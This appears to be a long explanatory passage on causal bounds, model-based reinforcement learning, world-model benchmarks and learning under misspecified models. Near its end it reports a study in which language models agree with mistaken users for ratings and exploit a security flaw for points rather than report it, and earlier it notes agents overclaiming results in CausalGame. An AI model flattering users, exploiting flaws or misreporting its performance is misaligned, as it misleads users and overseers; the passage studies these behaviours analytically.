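If an effect isn't identifiable, an agent can still calculate its possible range from the best and worst cases, as the observer of the medical AI did. In the records of ordinary play, half the gamblers choose machine 1 and win 15% of the time. If the other half had played machine 1, they could have won anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so P(win | do(machine 1)) lies between 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 and 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.575. The range for machine 2 is the same, so the agent can't rank the machines. This calculation assumes only that the records are representative and that the payouts stay the same.

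An imperfect experiment can narrow the range. In *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome*, Zhang and Bareinboim consider randomized trials in which some participants don't comply with their assigned treatment. Suppose 80% of gamblers sent to machine 2 actually play it, and 24% of all those sent there play it and win. If everyone had complied, between 24% and 44% would have won. The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20% didn't comply, and recruiting more gamblers doesn't narrow it. In 1994, Balke and Pearl derived the tightest possible bounds for such trials when the outcome has a limited number of values. These bounds require assignment to be random and to affect the outcome only through the treatment people take.

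An agent can also measure a proxy, something that carries information about the hidden cause. The gambler's inclination is an excellent proxy in the casino. If gamblers misreport it at random 20% of the time, going against the report still earns 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.39. An agent that knows this error rate can also recover the true figures of 0.15 and 0.45 from experiments within each reported group. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the payouts, that the agent takes the measurement before it intervenes, and that the proxy keeps the same relation to the hidden cause. In simulations by Song and Cai, making the observed action a stronger proxy for the hidden cause roughly halved the sequence model's disadvantage, from 0.254 to 0.132.

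A different experiment may settle the question. If the program asks each gambler's inclination and then assigns a machine at random, about 40 gamblers on each machine for each inclination are usually enough to tell 0.15 from 0.45. The inspectors' experiment could include a million gamblers and still not reveal the difference, because it combines gamblers with different inclinations. The new experiment works only if asking about an inclination doesn't change it and the casino doesn't alter its payouts during the test. It also assigns some gamblers to the machine on which they are less likely to win.

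Finally, the agent can report that the question is open. For the casino's records, a useful report would give the range of 7.5% to 57.5% for both machines and recommend randomising within each inclination. This helps only if someone can wait for the answer or collect the missing data. In CausalGame the agent has to submit a design, but it could still admit doubt in its report. In 39 sessions, agents claimed success for designs that fell clearly short. In one of them, GLM-4.7 wrote that it expected to exceed the 75% threshold, but only 50.1% of its drones survived.

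## Planning inside a learned simulator

The drone designers could test their ideas in a simulator that researchers had written for them. An agent without one can learn a world model from its own data and experiment inside that. This approach, model-based reinforcement learning, usually works as a loop:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and records each transition: the state, the action, the next state and the reward.
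2. It fits a world model to all its recorded transitions. The model is usually a neural network, though some agents write theirs as a program.
3. It searches for a good plan in the model, or trains a policy on simulated experience.
4. It carries out the plan or policy in the real environment, adds the new transitions to its records and returns to step 2.

A robot can try thousands of plans in the model without moving. A model-free agent, which learns its policy directly from real experience, has to act out every attempt. But the planner ranks plans by the model's predictions, and every learned model makes some wrong predictions.

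### How small errors grow

A rollout, or simulated sequence of steps, uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so an early error affects everything after it. If small differences in a robot's position double every ten steps, an error of one millimetre becomes about a metre after 100 steps. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) recorded 450 steps of the one-legged robot Hopper and replayed the same actions 1,000 times in a learned model. The simulated paths spread increasingly far apart, and the regular hopping motion faded.

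A result called the simulation lemma limits how badly such errors can distort the estimated value of a policy. The value is the expected total reward when a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is the discount. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its conditions:

- The model and the real environment have the same states, actions and discount, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1.
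- In every state and for every policy, the model's probabilities for the next state are within a total-variation distance ε of the true ones. This means that no event's probability is wrong by more than ε.
- The model's expected reward in each state is within ε_R of the true one.
- The same policy runs in both.

The difference between the policy's true value and its value in the model is then at most

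ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared in the second term because a wrong next state can change the value of everything that follows by up to 1/(1 − γ), and the model can make such an error at every step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Take a model that predicts rewards exactly and has a total-variation error of 0.01 per step. With a discount of 0.99, the bound is

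0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99.

The largest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the lemma rules out almost nothing. With a discount of 0.9, rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly matter, and the bound for the same model is 0.9 out of a possible 10.

Some of this looseness comes from the proof. As Lobel and Parr explain, the usual argument lets the model misplace another 1% of the total probability at every step, which would add up to an impossible 200% after 200 steps. In fact, the true and predicted distributions still overlap by at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps, or about 37% after 100. With exact rewards, this gives the smaller bound

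1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) = 100 − 50.25 = 49.75.

No smaller bound is possible under these conditions. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 per step and has a 1% chance of breaking permanently after each step, but the model leaves out the breakdowns. The machine's value is 100 under the model, but its true value is 50.25.

A bound of 99 covers the worst case, where the errors all push the value in the same direction. In practice they may partly cancel out, or fall in states that make little difference to the reward, so a bound this high does not mean that the model is useless or that its errors are large. But it does mean that a small one-step error does not guarantee a good long-range forecast. The guarantee is even weaker for planning, because the policy that looks best in the model can be worse than the truly best one by up to twice the error in value.

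The hardest condition to meet is that the error must be small in every state. Engineers usually measure the error on data like those the model learned from, and a model with an average error of 0.01 on such data can be completely wrong in a state the data don't include. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma that requires only the average error on the data but adds a term that grows as the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. A planner that searches for a better policy than past behaviour increases this term.

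### Searching for errors that pay

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. Of these, 900 are similar to what the agent has done before. Each is worth 60, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other 100 are unfamiliar and worth only 40 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 15. The errors average zero in both groups, so the model does not overestimate plans on average. But the highest estimate is typically about 78 among the unfamiliar plans and about 63 among the familiar ones. The planner therefore almost always chooses an unfamiliar plan, which has an estimated value of about 78 but is worth only 40.

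A planner searches for plans with high predicted reward, but a prediction can be high either because the plan is good or because the model overestimates its reward. Choosing a plan because of such an overestimate is called model exploitation. A more thorough search can make the problem worse because it finds more of these errors.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) uses a version of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player tries to survive. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned version of the game, scoring it by the number of steps it survived. Games lasted at most 2,100 steps, and the task counted as solved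 if the controller survived an average of 750.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller had an unusual advantage because its inputs included the simulator's internal state, which a player of the real game never sees.

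To fix this, they made the simulator less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted step, and they trained controllers at five temperatures. The scores are averages, and those from the real game are taken over 100 games.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned game | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
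| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in the learned game because the simulated monsters never fired, whatever it did. In the real game, it did slightly worse than a player that moved at random, which survived 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated fireballs moved unpredictably, and the controller had to learn to avoid them. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less.

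Scores in the learned game don't show which temperature is best, because they are highest at the temperature where the real scores are lowest. Finding the best temperature required testing the controllers in the real game. Random noise also makes the simulator harder everywhere, including where its predictions were already right.

### Which errors new data correct

Many of these exploits disappear if the agent goes on to act in the real environment. The agent tries its trick in the real game, the monsters fire anyway, and the model learns this from the new transitions. An overoptimistic model leads the agent to take the action that exposes the error, as the Governor's model did with the cobra bounty. Ha and Schmidhuber needed only one round of data collection, but they recommend repeated rounds for harder tasks, where a player that moves at random never reaches the later parts.

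In offline reinforcement learning, this correction never happens. The agent has to learn from a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's, because trying out unfinished policies would be too costly or dangerous. However long it trains in its model, it gets no new information about the world.

Overly pessimistic errors can last even if the agent keeps collecting data, as the lever agent's did. Suppose a warehouse robot's model wrongly predicts that the robot will slip on a ramp. The planner sends the robot the long way round, so its model of that route keeps improving, but it collects no data about the ramp.

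An error can also remain in states that the agent visits constantly, because the agent usually trains its model to predict the next state accurately but uses it to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) call this difference objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, models that predicted the next step better did not always lead to better control. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe this lack of correlation between prediction accuracy and control performance as common in their survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

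For example, if a fireball covers 20 of the 4,000 pixels in an image, a model that leaves it out can still predict 99.5% of the pixels correctly. A network too small to learn everything may use its capacity on the walls, and training on more images of the same kind would not change that. With enough capacity and data, it would learn the fireballs too, so the mismatch matters most when either is limited.

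Lambert and colleagues propose giving some training examples more weight than others. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also argues for changing what the model learns to do well. The simulation lemma's dependence on the horizon is already tight, so a better proof would not help much. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that an agent with a single fixed task can often tolerate the mismatch because its model only has to be accurate in the states its current policy visits, which is no longer enough when the environment changes.

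### Planning with several models at once

One repair is to train several models and use their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, do this with an algorithm named PETS:

1. Draw five random samples from the recorded transitions, with repeats allowed, and train one network on each. Each network gives a probability distribution for the next state instead of a single prediction.
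2. Generate many candidate sequences of actions.
3. Simulate each sequence 20 times, spread over the five networks, and average the predicted rewards.
4. Generate new candidates close to the best ones and score them in the same way.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the real state and plan again from there.

Averaging across the networks makes exploitation harder, because a trick that works in one usually fails in the others. If a trick scores 100 in one network and 0 in the other four, its average is 20, so PETS prefers an ordinary plan that scores 50 in all five. But PETS doesn't penalise disagreement itself, so a trick that scores 100 in three networks and 0 in the other two averages 60 and beats the ordinary plan.

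The design also separates residual uncertainty from chance. If one network predicts a wide range of outcomes, it models the result as partly random. If the networks make confident but different predictions, the agent lacks data. An agent that explores should therefore look for disagreement between networks rather than randomness.

On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed one eighth as much data as soft actor-critic and 1/125 as much as proximal policy optimisation, both of which are model-free methods. Of the kinds of model Chua and colleagues compared, a single network that ignored both forms of uncertainty did worst. They also warn that a single network's predicted range is arbitrary for inputs far from its training data, so a narrow range there doesn't mean the prediction is accurate.

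### Short rollouts from real states

Another fix is to stop each rollout before its errors grow large. In model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an algorithm from Janner and colleagues, the agent picks a random state from its real records, simulates a few steps from there with its current policy, and stores the simulated transitions. It repeats this many times. The policy can learn from such short rollouts because a separate network estimates the reward that comes after them. Since the starting states come from all stages of real episodes, the agent still practises the late stages of a task without simulating the earlier ones.

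On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million. The best schedule for Hopper began with one-step rollouts and gradually lengthened them to 15 steps. One-step rollouts alone kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for the policy to learn well.

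The performance guarantee that Janner and colleagues first derived for the method was strongest with rollouts of length zero, which means not using the model. They had assumed that the model gets worse quickly as the policy moves away from the data. They then measured this and found that the model got worse more slowly with more training data. A guarantee based on the measured rate can justify short rollouts.

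They also checked whether a trained Hopper policy exploited errors in the model by comparing its reward in the model with its real reward. The two matched closely, and in their other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward. This is good evidence that short rollouts worked in these tasks, where the agent kept collecting real data. But limiting rollout length can't help if the first simulated step is wrong, so *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the method to continue rollouts only where the model appears reliable.

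### Penalties for uncertain predictions

An agent that learns offline can't test its plans, so it has a stronger reason to avoid what it doesn't know. *MOPO* (2020) presents a method that subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r(s, a) is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u(s, a) is the model's estimated uncertainty, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The agent trains an ensemble on the fixed records, simulates short rollouts from recorded states, and trains its policy on the penalised rewards. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes this procedure as a single round of MBPO with a penalty added.

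In the example of the 1,000 plans, a penalty of twice the standard deviation of the error lowers the estimate for the best familiar plan from 63 to 61 and for the best unfamiliar one from 78 to 48. The planner therefore chooses a familiar plan and gets 60. But the agent would also reject an unfamiliar plan with a true value of 80 and an accurate estimate, because the penalty would lower that estimate to 50.

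*MOReL* (2020) instead treats an action as unknown in a given state if the ensemble's predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold. In the simulation, an unknown action ends the episode in a state named HALT, with a large negative reward. The policy can still rely on the model wherever the networks agree.

MOPO's policy is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy that keeps to situations where uncertainty is low, but only if the uncertainty estimate is at least as large as the model's true error. In practice the estimate is a rule of thumb based on the ensemble, and it may be too small. Too much caution is also a problem. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when its records include an expert's decisions. Still, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline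 Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) successfully adapts the method to real robots.

The penalty is the opposite of the lever agent's optimism, which helped it by adding a bonus to uncertain levers. An agent that can safely try things needs the bonus, since a penalty would keep it away from the warehouse ramp for good. The bonus doesn't help an agent restricted to fixed records, because that agent can't collect the data that would reduce its uncertainty.

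### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

All these uses of an ensemble assume that the networks disagree where they are wrong. Their disagreement shows how much a prediction depends on each network's data sample and random starting point, so it can't reveal an error that all of them share.

The store manager's confounded records would produce such an error. Five networks trained on random samples of them would all learn the same misleading probability that an empty store fills up without an order. With more records, the networks would agree even more closely, and a method like MOPO would apply almost no penalty to the wrong prediction.

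Networks can also agree because the data contains too little variety. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models Dream of Success* that if each situation in the data comes with only one action, a model can fit every outcome without learning what a different action would have done. Suppose the robot in every recording closes its gripper correctly on a cup and lifts it. A network can predict the lift from the cup's position alone and ignore the gripper. Five such networks would all predict a successful lift even when the gripper closes on empty air.

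### Robot simulators in 2026

Learned simulators now work well in many games and simulated control tasks. Chu and colleagues report that agents trained on imagined rollouts can match or outperform model-free agents in Atari games, continuous control and Minecraft. Robots that handle objects are a harder case. Their world models generate video of what the robot's cameras would see, and a convincing video may show the wrong outcome. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) translated generated videos into actions for a real robot. The robot's success rate was close to zero with videos from most models and 40.74% with videos from the best one.

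*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen et al., 2026) tests world models' predictions against real events. A person or a control policy operates a real robot while the researchers record its cameras and motor commands. The world model then receives the first image and the full list of commands, and must generate the rest of the video. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The benchmark has 335 recorded episodes, including 100 in which a person performs the tasks by hand. The episodes in which a person controlled the robot last about two minutes each, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them fail, so a model that always shows success does badly.

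In one example, the real gripper closes without picking up the fruit, but the model's video shows a successful grasp. To score such outcomes, a vision-language model checks the last frame of each generated video against statements that are true of the real last frame, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". A separate score measures whether the arm and the objects are in the right places throughout the video. The table shows both scores, out of 100, for the five models tested on AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot operated by a person.

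| Model | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, whole episode | Positions, first 30 seconds | Positions, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |

Every score falls over the longer period, as expected if errors build up. The models also predict the robot much better than the things it touches. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position but only 45.4 for the objects. The motor commands nearly determine where the arm goes, but what happens to the fruit depends on details of contact that are barely visible in the image.

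GE-Sim 2.0 may lead because it receives the commands as a map drawn onto the image. But its developers had also trained it on an earlier version of the same robot, and its lead in the combined score shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8 on a different robot. The outcome score counts both failures predicted as successes and successes predicted as failures. In another example, the real robot closes all the drawers, but the model predicts that one stays open. The benchmark therefore shows that these models often get outcomes wrong, but not how often they turn a failure into a success.

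Xu and colleagues measured that directly with Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts both future images and the chance of success. They took successful demonstrations in a simulator and altered the actions, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. Then they ran the altered actions to see which ones failed. After further training on the usual data, the model still gave 80% of 484 failed attempts a success score above 0.5. *MiraBench* (2026) suggests that such models default to predicting success because most of the attempts in their training data succeed. In one of its cases, a model was told that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but it generated a video of a clean lift.

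Xu and colleagues tried training the model on the altered attempts, with their real outcomes. This reduced the 80% to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. Altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average scores of successful and failed attempts, compared with only 0.014 for the same number of fresh failures by the robot's own policy and the same amount of training. The altered demonstrations include different actions from the same starting point, which the original data lacked. On a real arm moving a cup, the model depicted 10 out of 30 failures as more like a success, down from 27.

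A model can also become less optimistic without learning to tell success from failure. On one group of longer tasks, it gave high scores to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low scores to 99% of successes. Better predictions did not make the robots more successful. In the main simulated tasks, they succeeded 96.55% of the time with the new training and 96.80% with ordinary extra training. In a second simulator, the training that made the model most sensitive to altered actions reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Four times as much of the same training raised it to 26.

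## Agents whose possible models exclude the truth

Sometimes every model an agent considers is wrong. More data can still make the agent more confident, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate this with a fair coin and an agent that considers only four values for the probability of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If 50 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 grow by a factor of

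(0.6 × 0.4)⁵⁰ / (0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰,

or about 800. In the long run the agent becomes certain of 0.6.

That value wins because it is closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence,

K(θ) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/q_θ(y)),

where q(y) is the true probability of result y, and q_θ(y) is its probability under candidate θ. The divergence is zero for a candidate that is exactly right. Here it is 0.020 for 0.6, 0.087 for 0.3, and larger for the other two. Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the candidates with the smallest divergence.

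Two false candidates can also fit the data equally well in the long run. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as its probability of heads. Each head triples the odds of 0.75, and each tail triples the odds of 0.25. Starting from even odds, a surplus of five heads makes the agent 99.6% sure of 0.75. Because the coin is fair, the surplus keeps shifting between heads and tails, so the agent never stops switching between being almost certain of one false value and almost certain of the other.

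### Actions that change which model fits best

The coin behaves the same way whatever the agent believes. In most problems, though, the agent's actions affect which false model fits best.

Esponda and Pouzo use an example from the economists Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, in which a worker overestimates their ability. Average output is (ability + effort) × return, and the worker wants to learn the return. Suppose the true ability and the true return are both 1, but the worker is certain their ability is 2. The worker's payoff is output minus half the square of effort, so the best effort equals the return.

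The worker starts with a correct estimate of the return and an effort of 1. Output averages 2, but the worker expected 3 and concludes that the return is only 2/3. The worker then reduces effort to 2/3, output falls to 5/3, and the estimated return falls to 0.625. Both effort and the estimated return eventually settle at about 0.618. At that point the worker's model predicts output correctly, since (2 + 0.618) × 0.618 and (1 + 0.618) × 1 are both about 1.618. Learning from experience has made the worker's estimate wrong, and the worker earns 5% less as a result.

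Such an end point is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define for one or more agents. For one agent, let σ(a) be the share of the time it takes action a, and let Q(y | a) and Q_θ(y | a) be the probabilities of result y in reality and under candidate θ. The divergence is now an average over the agent's own actions:

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) Σ Q(y | a) ln(Q(y | a)/Q_θ(y | a)).

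The shares σ are a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

- Every action with σ(a) > 0 has the highest expected payoff under the belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to candidates that minimise K(σ, θ).

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

An agent can also get stuck when the truth is among its candidates, as the lever agent did. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) gives examples with many false equilibrium beliefs. In one, the average result of action x is α + βx, and the agent's best choice is to set x equal to its estimate of the slope β. Suppose α and β are both 10, but the agent believes that the average is 34 + 4x. It chooses x = 4, expects 50 and gets 50, so its false belief is a self-confirming equilibrium. Trying another action would correct the belief.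 At x = 5 the agent would expect 54 and get 60, and the true line is the only candidate that fits both results.

The overconfident worker gains much less from varying their effort. After equal numbers of trials with efforts of 0.5 and 1, the best-fitting return is 0.64. Repeating the trials doesn't change this estimate, because the worker is sure that their ability is 2, and no return fits both results at that ability.

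Some misspecified agents never settle on one action. In an example that goes back to Nyarko, a seller can charge 2 or 10. The seller sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20. The seller assumes that sales are *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5, which excludes the true line, 42 − 4 × price. If the seller charges only 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price, which predicts a revenue of 100 at the high price. So the seller tries 10, earns much less than predicted, returns to 2, and later tries 10 again. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 in one period out of 36 and still expects to sell 6.7 units at that price, although actual sales at that price average 2.

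Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, cover agents that keep switching actions by defining the largest set of actions that justify one another. For any set of actions A, let Γ(A) contain each action that is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in A. They apply Γ repeatedly, starting with all available actions, and drop the actions it leaves out each time. The remaining actions are Berk-Nash rationalizable, and they include every action the agent takes infinitely often.

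### A model of sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain why it persists. In the paper's model, an agent whose goal is to get good ratings either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects the user, and then gets a good or a bad rating. The rating is good with probability p_S if the agent agrees and p_H if it corrects the user.

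Its candidate models have one parameter, θ. Each says that agreeing earns a good rating with probability θ, and correcting with probability 1 − θ. The agent can't represent a user who likes both or dislikes both. It therefore treats a good rating for agreeing and a bad rating for correcting as the same evidence, and its best-fitting θ is the share of rounds that ended in one of these two ways. If the agent agrees in a share σ of rounds, that is

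θ* = σp_S + (1 − σ)(1 − p_H).

The agent prefers to agree if θ* is above 0.5 and to correct if it is below. Since θ* is a weighted average of p_S and 1 − p_H, it is below 0.5 for every possible history only if p_S and 1 − p_H are both below 0.5. Honest correction is therefore the only rationalizable action exactly when p_H > 0.5 > p_S. The table shows what the agent would believe in four environments.

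| p_S | p_H | θ* after only agreeing | θ* after only correcting | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Correcting |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Agreeing |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Either one |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Neither |

In the third environment, honesty earns more, but an agent that always agrees has a θ* of 0.6 and expects corrections to earn good ratings only 40% of the time. If the agent starts with a uniform prior and breaks ties with a coin toss, it has a 23% chance of ending up agreeing forever, according to a random-walk calculation like the one for the lever agent.

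Forced exploration would fix the lever agent's error, but a modest amount doesn't fix this agent's. If this agent corrects one user in ten whatever it believes, then after 10,000 rounds it has made about 1,000 corrections, and about 800 of them earned good ratings. But θ* is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, so the agent expects good ratings for only 44% of corrections and still prefers to agree. It would have to correct more than a quarter of users before its preference changed. Thompson sampling doesn't help either once agreeing has a clear lead, because each agreement also makes the agent more certain of its estimate for corrections. A separate success rate for each action would expose the error, and the agent could calculate these rates from the records it already has.

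In the fourth environment, taking either action makes the other look better. Xu and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent alternates between the two. An agent that remembers its whole history would also keep switching forever, but it would agree in only about 25% of rounds, because that share keeps θ* at 0.5.

The paper compares this agent with one that has a correct model, which is honest whenever p_H > p_S. But the second agent already knows both probabilities, and an agent that had to learn them separately could also settle on agreeing if it never tried correcting. The boundary is at 0.5 because the first agent assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1. If it assumed that they add up to 1.4, the boundary would be at 0.7. The paper also applies the same equations to hallucination, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement and a truthful answer in place of a correction.

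### Experiments on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each round, a simulated user stated a false belief, for example that the earth is flat, and the model either agreed or corrected the user. A program then drew a score of 0 or 1 with probability p_S or p_H. The researchers gave the model its last ten rounds and instructed it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check the history for what earned it.

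The researchers used a 10 × 10 grid of values for p_S and p_H, with ten runs of 50 rounds at each point. They measured how often the model agreed in the last fifth of a run, and how often it switched. The results broadly matched the four regions:

- With p_H high and p_S low, the median rate of agreeing was close to zero for every model.
- With p_S high and p_H low, the models agreed almost all the time.
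- With both high, runs varied widely, and some models got stuck on agreeing.
- With both low, the models switched most often.

The first two results are weak evidence for the theory, since any agent that follows its instructions and learns from the scores would behave that way. The other two are stronger evidence, but an agent whose model can represent the truth could produce a similar pattern if its memory were short. Suppose such an agent keeps separate estimates for the two actions, remembers only the last ten rounds, and assumes a 50% success rate for any action missing from its memory. If both actions usually succeed, it tends to stay with the one it is using. If both usually fail, it keeps going back to the one it has forgotten.

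A better test would give the models a fixed history, such as eight agreements, six of which scored well, and two corrections, both of which scored well. An agent with only θ would count six rounds in favour of agreeing and four in favour of correcting, so it would agree. An agent with separate estimates would compare a 75% success rate for agreeing with 100% for correcting, so it would correct.

The experiment also changed only the models' input text. Xu and colleagues aim to explain sycophancy that arises through a different learning process, in which training on human feedback changes a model's parameters. They assume that earlier training left the models with a belief that ties satisfaction to agreement, but they infer this belief from behaviour and never measure it.

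Their second experiment concerns deception. The model could report a security flaw for a certain 10 points, or exploit it for 100 points at the risk of losing 100 if caught. Exploiting is worthwhile if the probability of being caught is below

(100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45.

The researchers varied the true probability from 0 to 1 and used prompts to set three kinds of belief. They told the overconfident agent that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". They told the pessimistic agent that the risk was above 90%. A third agent had to use the observed frequency but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%.

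The overconfident agent exploited the flaw almost every time, even when it was always caught, while the pessimistic agent almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. The third agent exploited it less often as the risk rose, but often didn't stop entirely when the risk was above 0.45. This shows that these models can keep acting on an assigned belief despite contrary evidence. The experiment doesn't show that language models form such beliefs on their own, because the prompts supplied the beliefs and one prompt discouraged updating.

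Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs rather than on the size of rewards, and they recommend building agents that can't represent the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. In their deception model, however, the size of the penalty matters, while the exact risk often doesn't. If the penalty for being caught were 900 points, an agent whose risk estimate had reached its ceiling of 10% would expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0 points from exploiting, and would prefer the 10 points for reporting. To limit a model's beliefs, they propose methods that include curating training data, adding a separate risk module that can't output low risks, and removing internal circuits. They tested none of these methods, because their experiments used only prompts.

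### Evidence that every candidate rules out

The original Berk-Nash theory assumes that every possible result has positive probability under at least one candidate model. The server agent with no model of unaided recovery violates this assumption, so it needs another rule for revising its beliefs.

Halpern and colleagues give such an agent a conditional probability system, which is a set of fallback beliefs. For every set F of models, it contains the probabilities μ_F that the agent would assign if it learned that the true model is in F. After an observation o that its current beliefs rule out, the agent finds the set E of all models that allow o, adopts the fallback for that set, and weights each model M by how well it predicted o:

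new probability of M ∝ μ_E(M) × P(o | M).

In this version of the cobra story, the snake population can be at level 0, 1 or 2. The level is 1 by default, hunting lowers it by 1, and breeding raises it by 2. A bounty makes people both hunt and breed snakes. The Governor loses 2 units of utility for each level of snakes, and 1 more if he pays for hunting. His model leaves out breeding, so he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty (no snakes, but the cost of paying) and −2 without it. He offers the bounty, the population rises to level 2, and his utility is −5. His model gave this result probability zero, so he switches to his fallback model, which includes breeding. It predicts −5 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he withdraws the bounty.

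This works so quickly because his fallback model is the true one. If he had instead fallen back on a model in which the population is 2 whatever he does, he would still have withdrawn the bounty to save its cost. The population would then have dropped to 1, and he would have needed another fallback. Halpern and colleagues prove that such revisions eventually stop if chance plays no part and the fallbacks include the true model. The agent can still end up with a false belief, as the tribe that prays before sunrise does.

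The server agent needs only a small fallback, such as the undecided agent's two hypotheses. With those, four unaided recoveries are enough to convince it that restarts don't help. But someone has to include the true hypothesis in the fallback beforehand.

When outcomes depend on chance, an agent may never see a result that its false model rules out. In another example by Halpern and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and both succeed half the time. It considers only two models, one in which right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, and one with these figures reversed. When it keeps choosing right, it succeeds half the time, so it becomes convinced that left is better. It then chooses left, and the same thing happens. It keeps switching forever and never uses its fallback beliefs, because both models allow success or failure on any try.

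The agent could still notice that something is wrong by checking its forecasts against results. Whatever probabilities it gives the two models, it expects its chosen action to succeed at least 62.5% of the time. Over 400 rounds, it would expect at least 250 successes but get about 200, a shortfall of five standard deviations. A rule that triggers revision after persistently poor forecasts would catch this error, which a rule that waits for an impossible result would miss.

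Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its models are incomplete but can't say what is missing. It gives each action *a* a probability ξ(*a*) of an unforeseeable result and puts a value v* on learning something of that kind. The value of the action is then

ξ(*a*)v* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (its value under the known models).

In the story of the tribe, a day with prayer and a sunrise is worth 9, and a day with neither is worth 0. Suppose a sunrise without prayer would be worth 10, and each day counts for 1% less than the day before. Praying forever is worth 900. Skipping one day is worth 891 if the tribe's belief is right and 1,000 if it is wrong. With v* at 1,000, the tribe should skip a day if it sees more than an 8% chance of a surprise. If each day counts for 10% less, the threshold rises to 47%. The tribe has to guess both v* and ξ, since by definition it can't foresee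 what it would learn.

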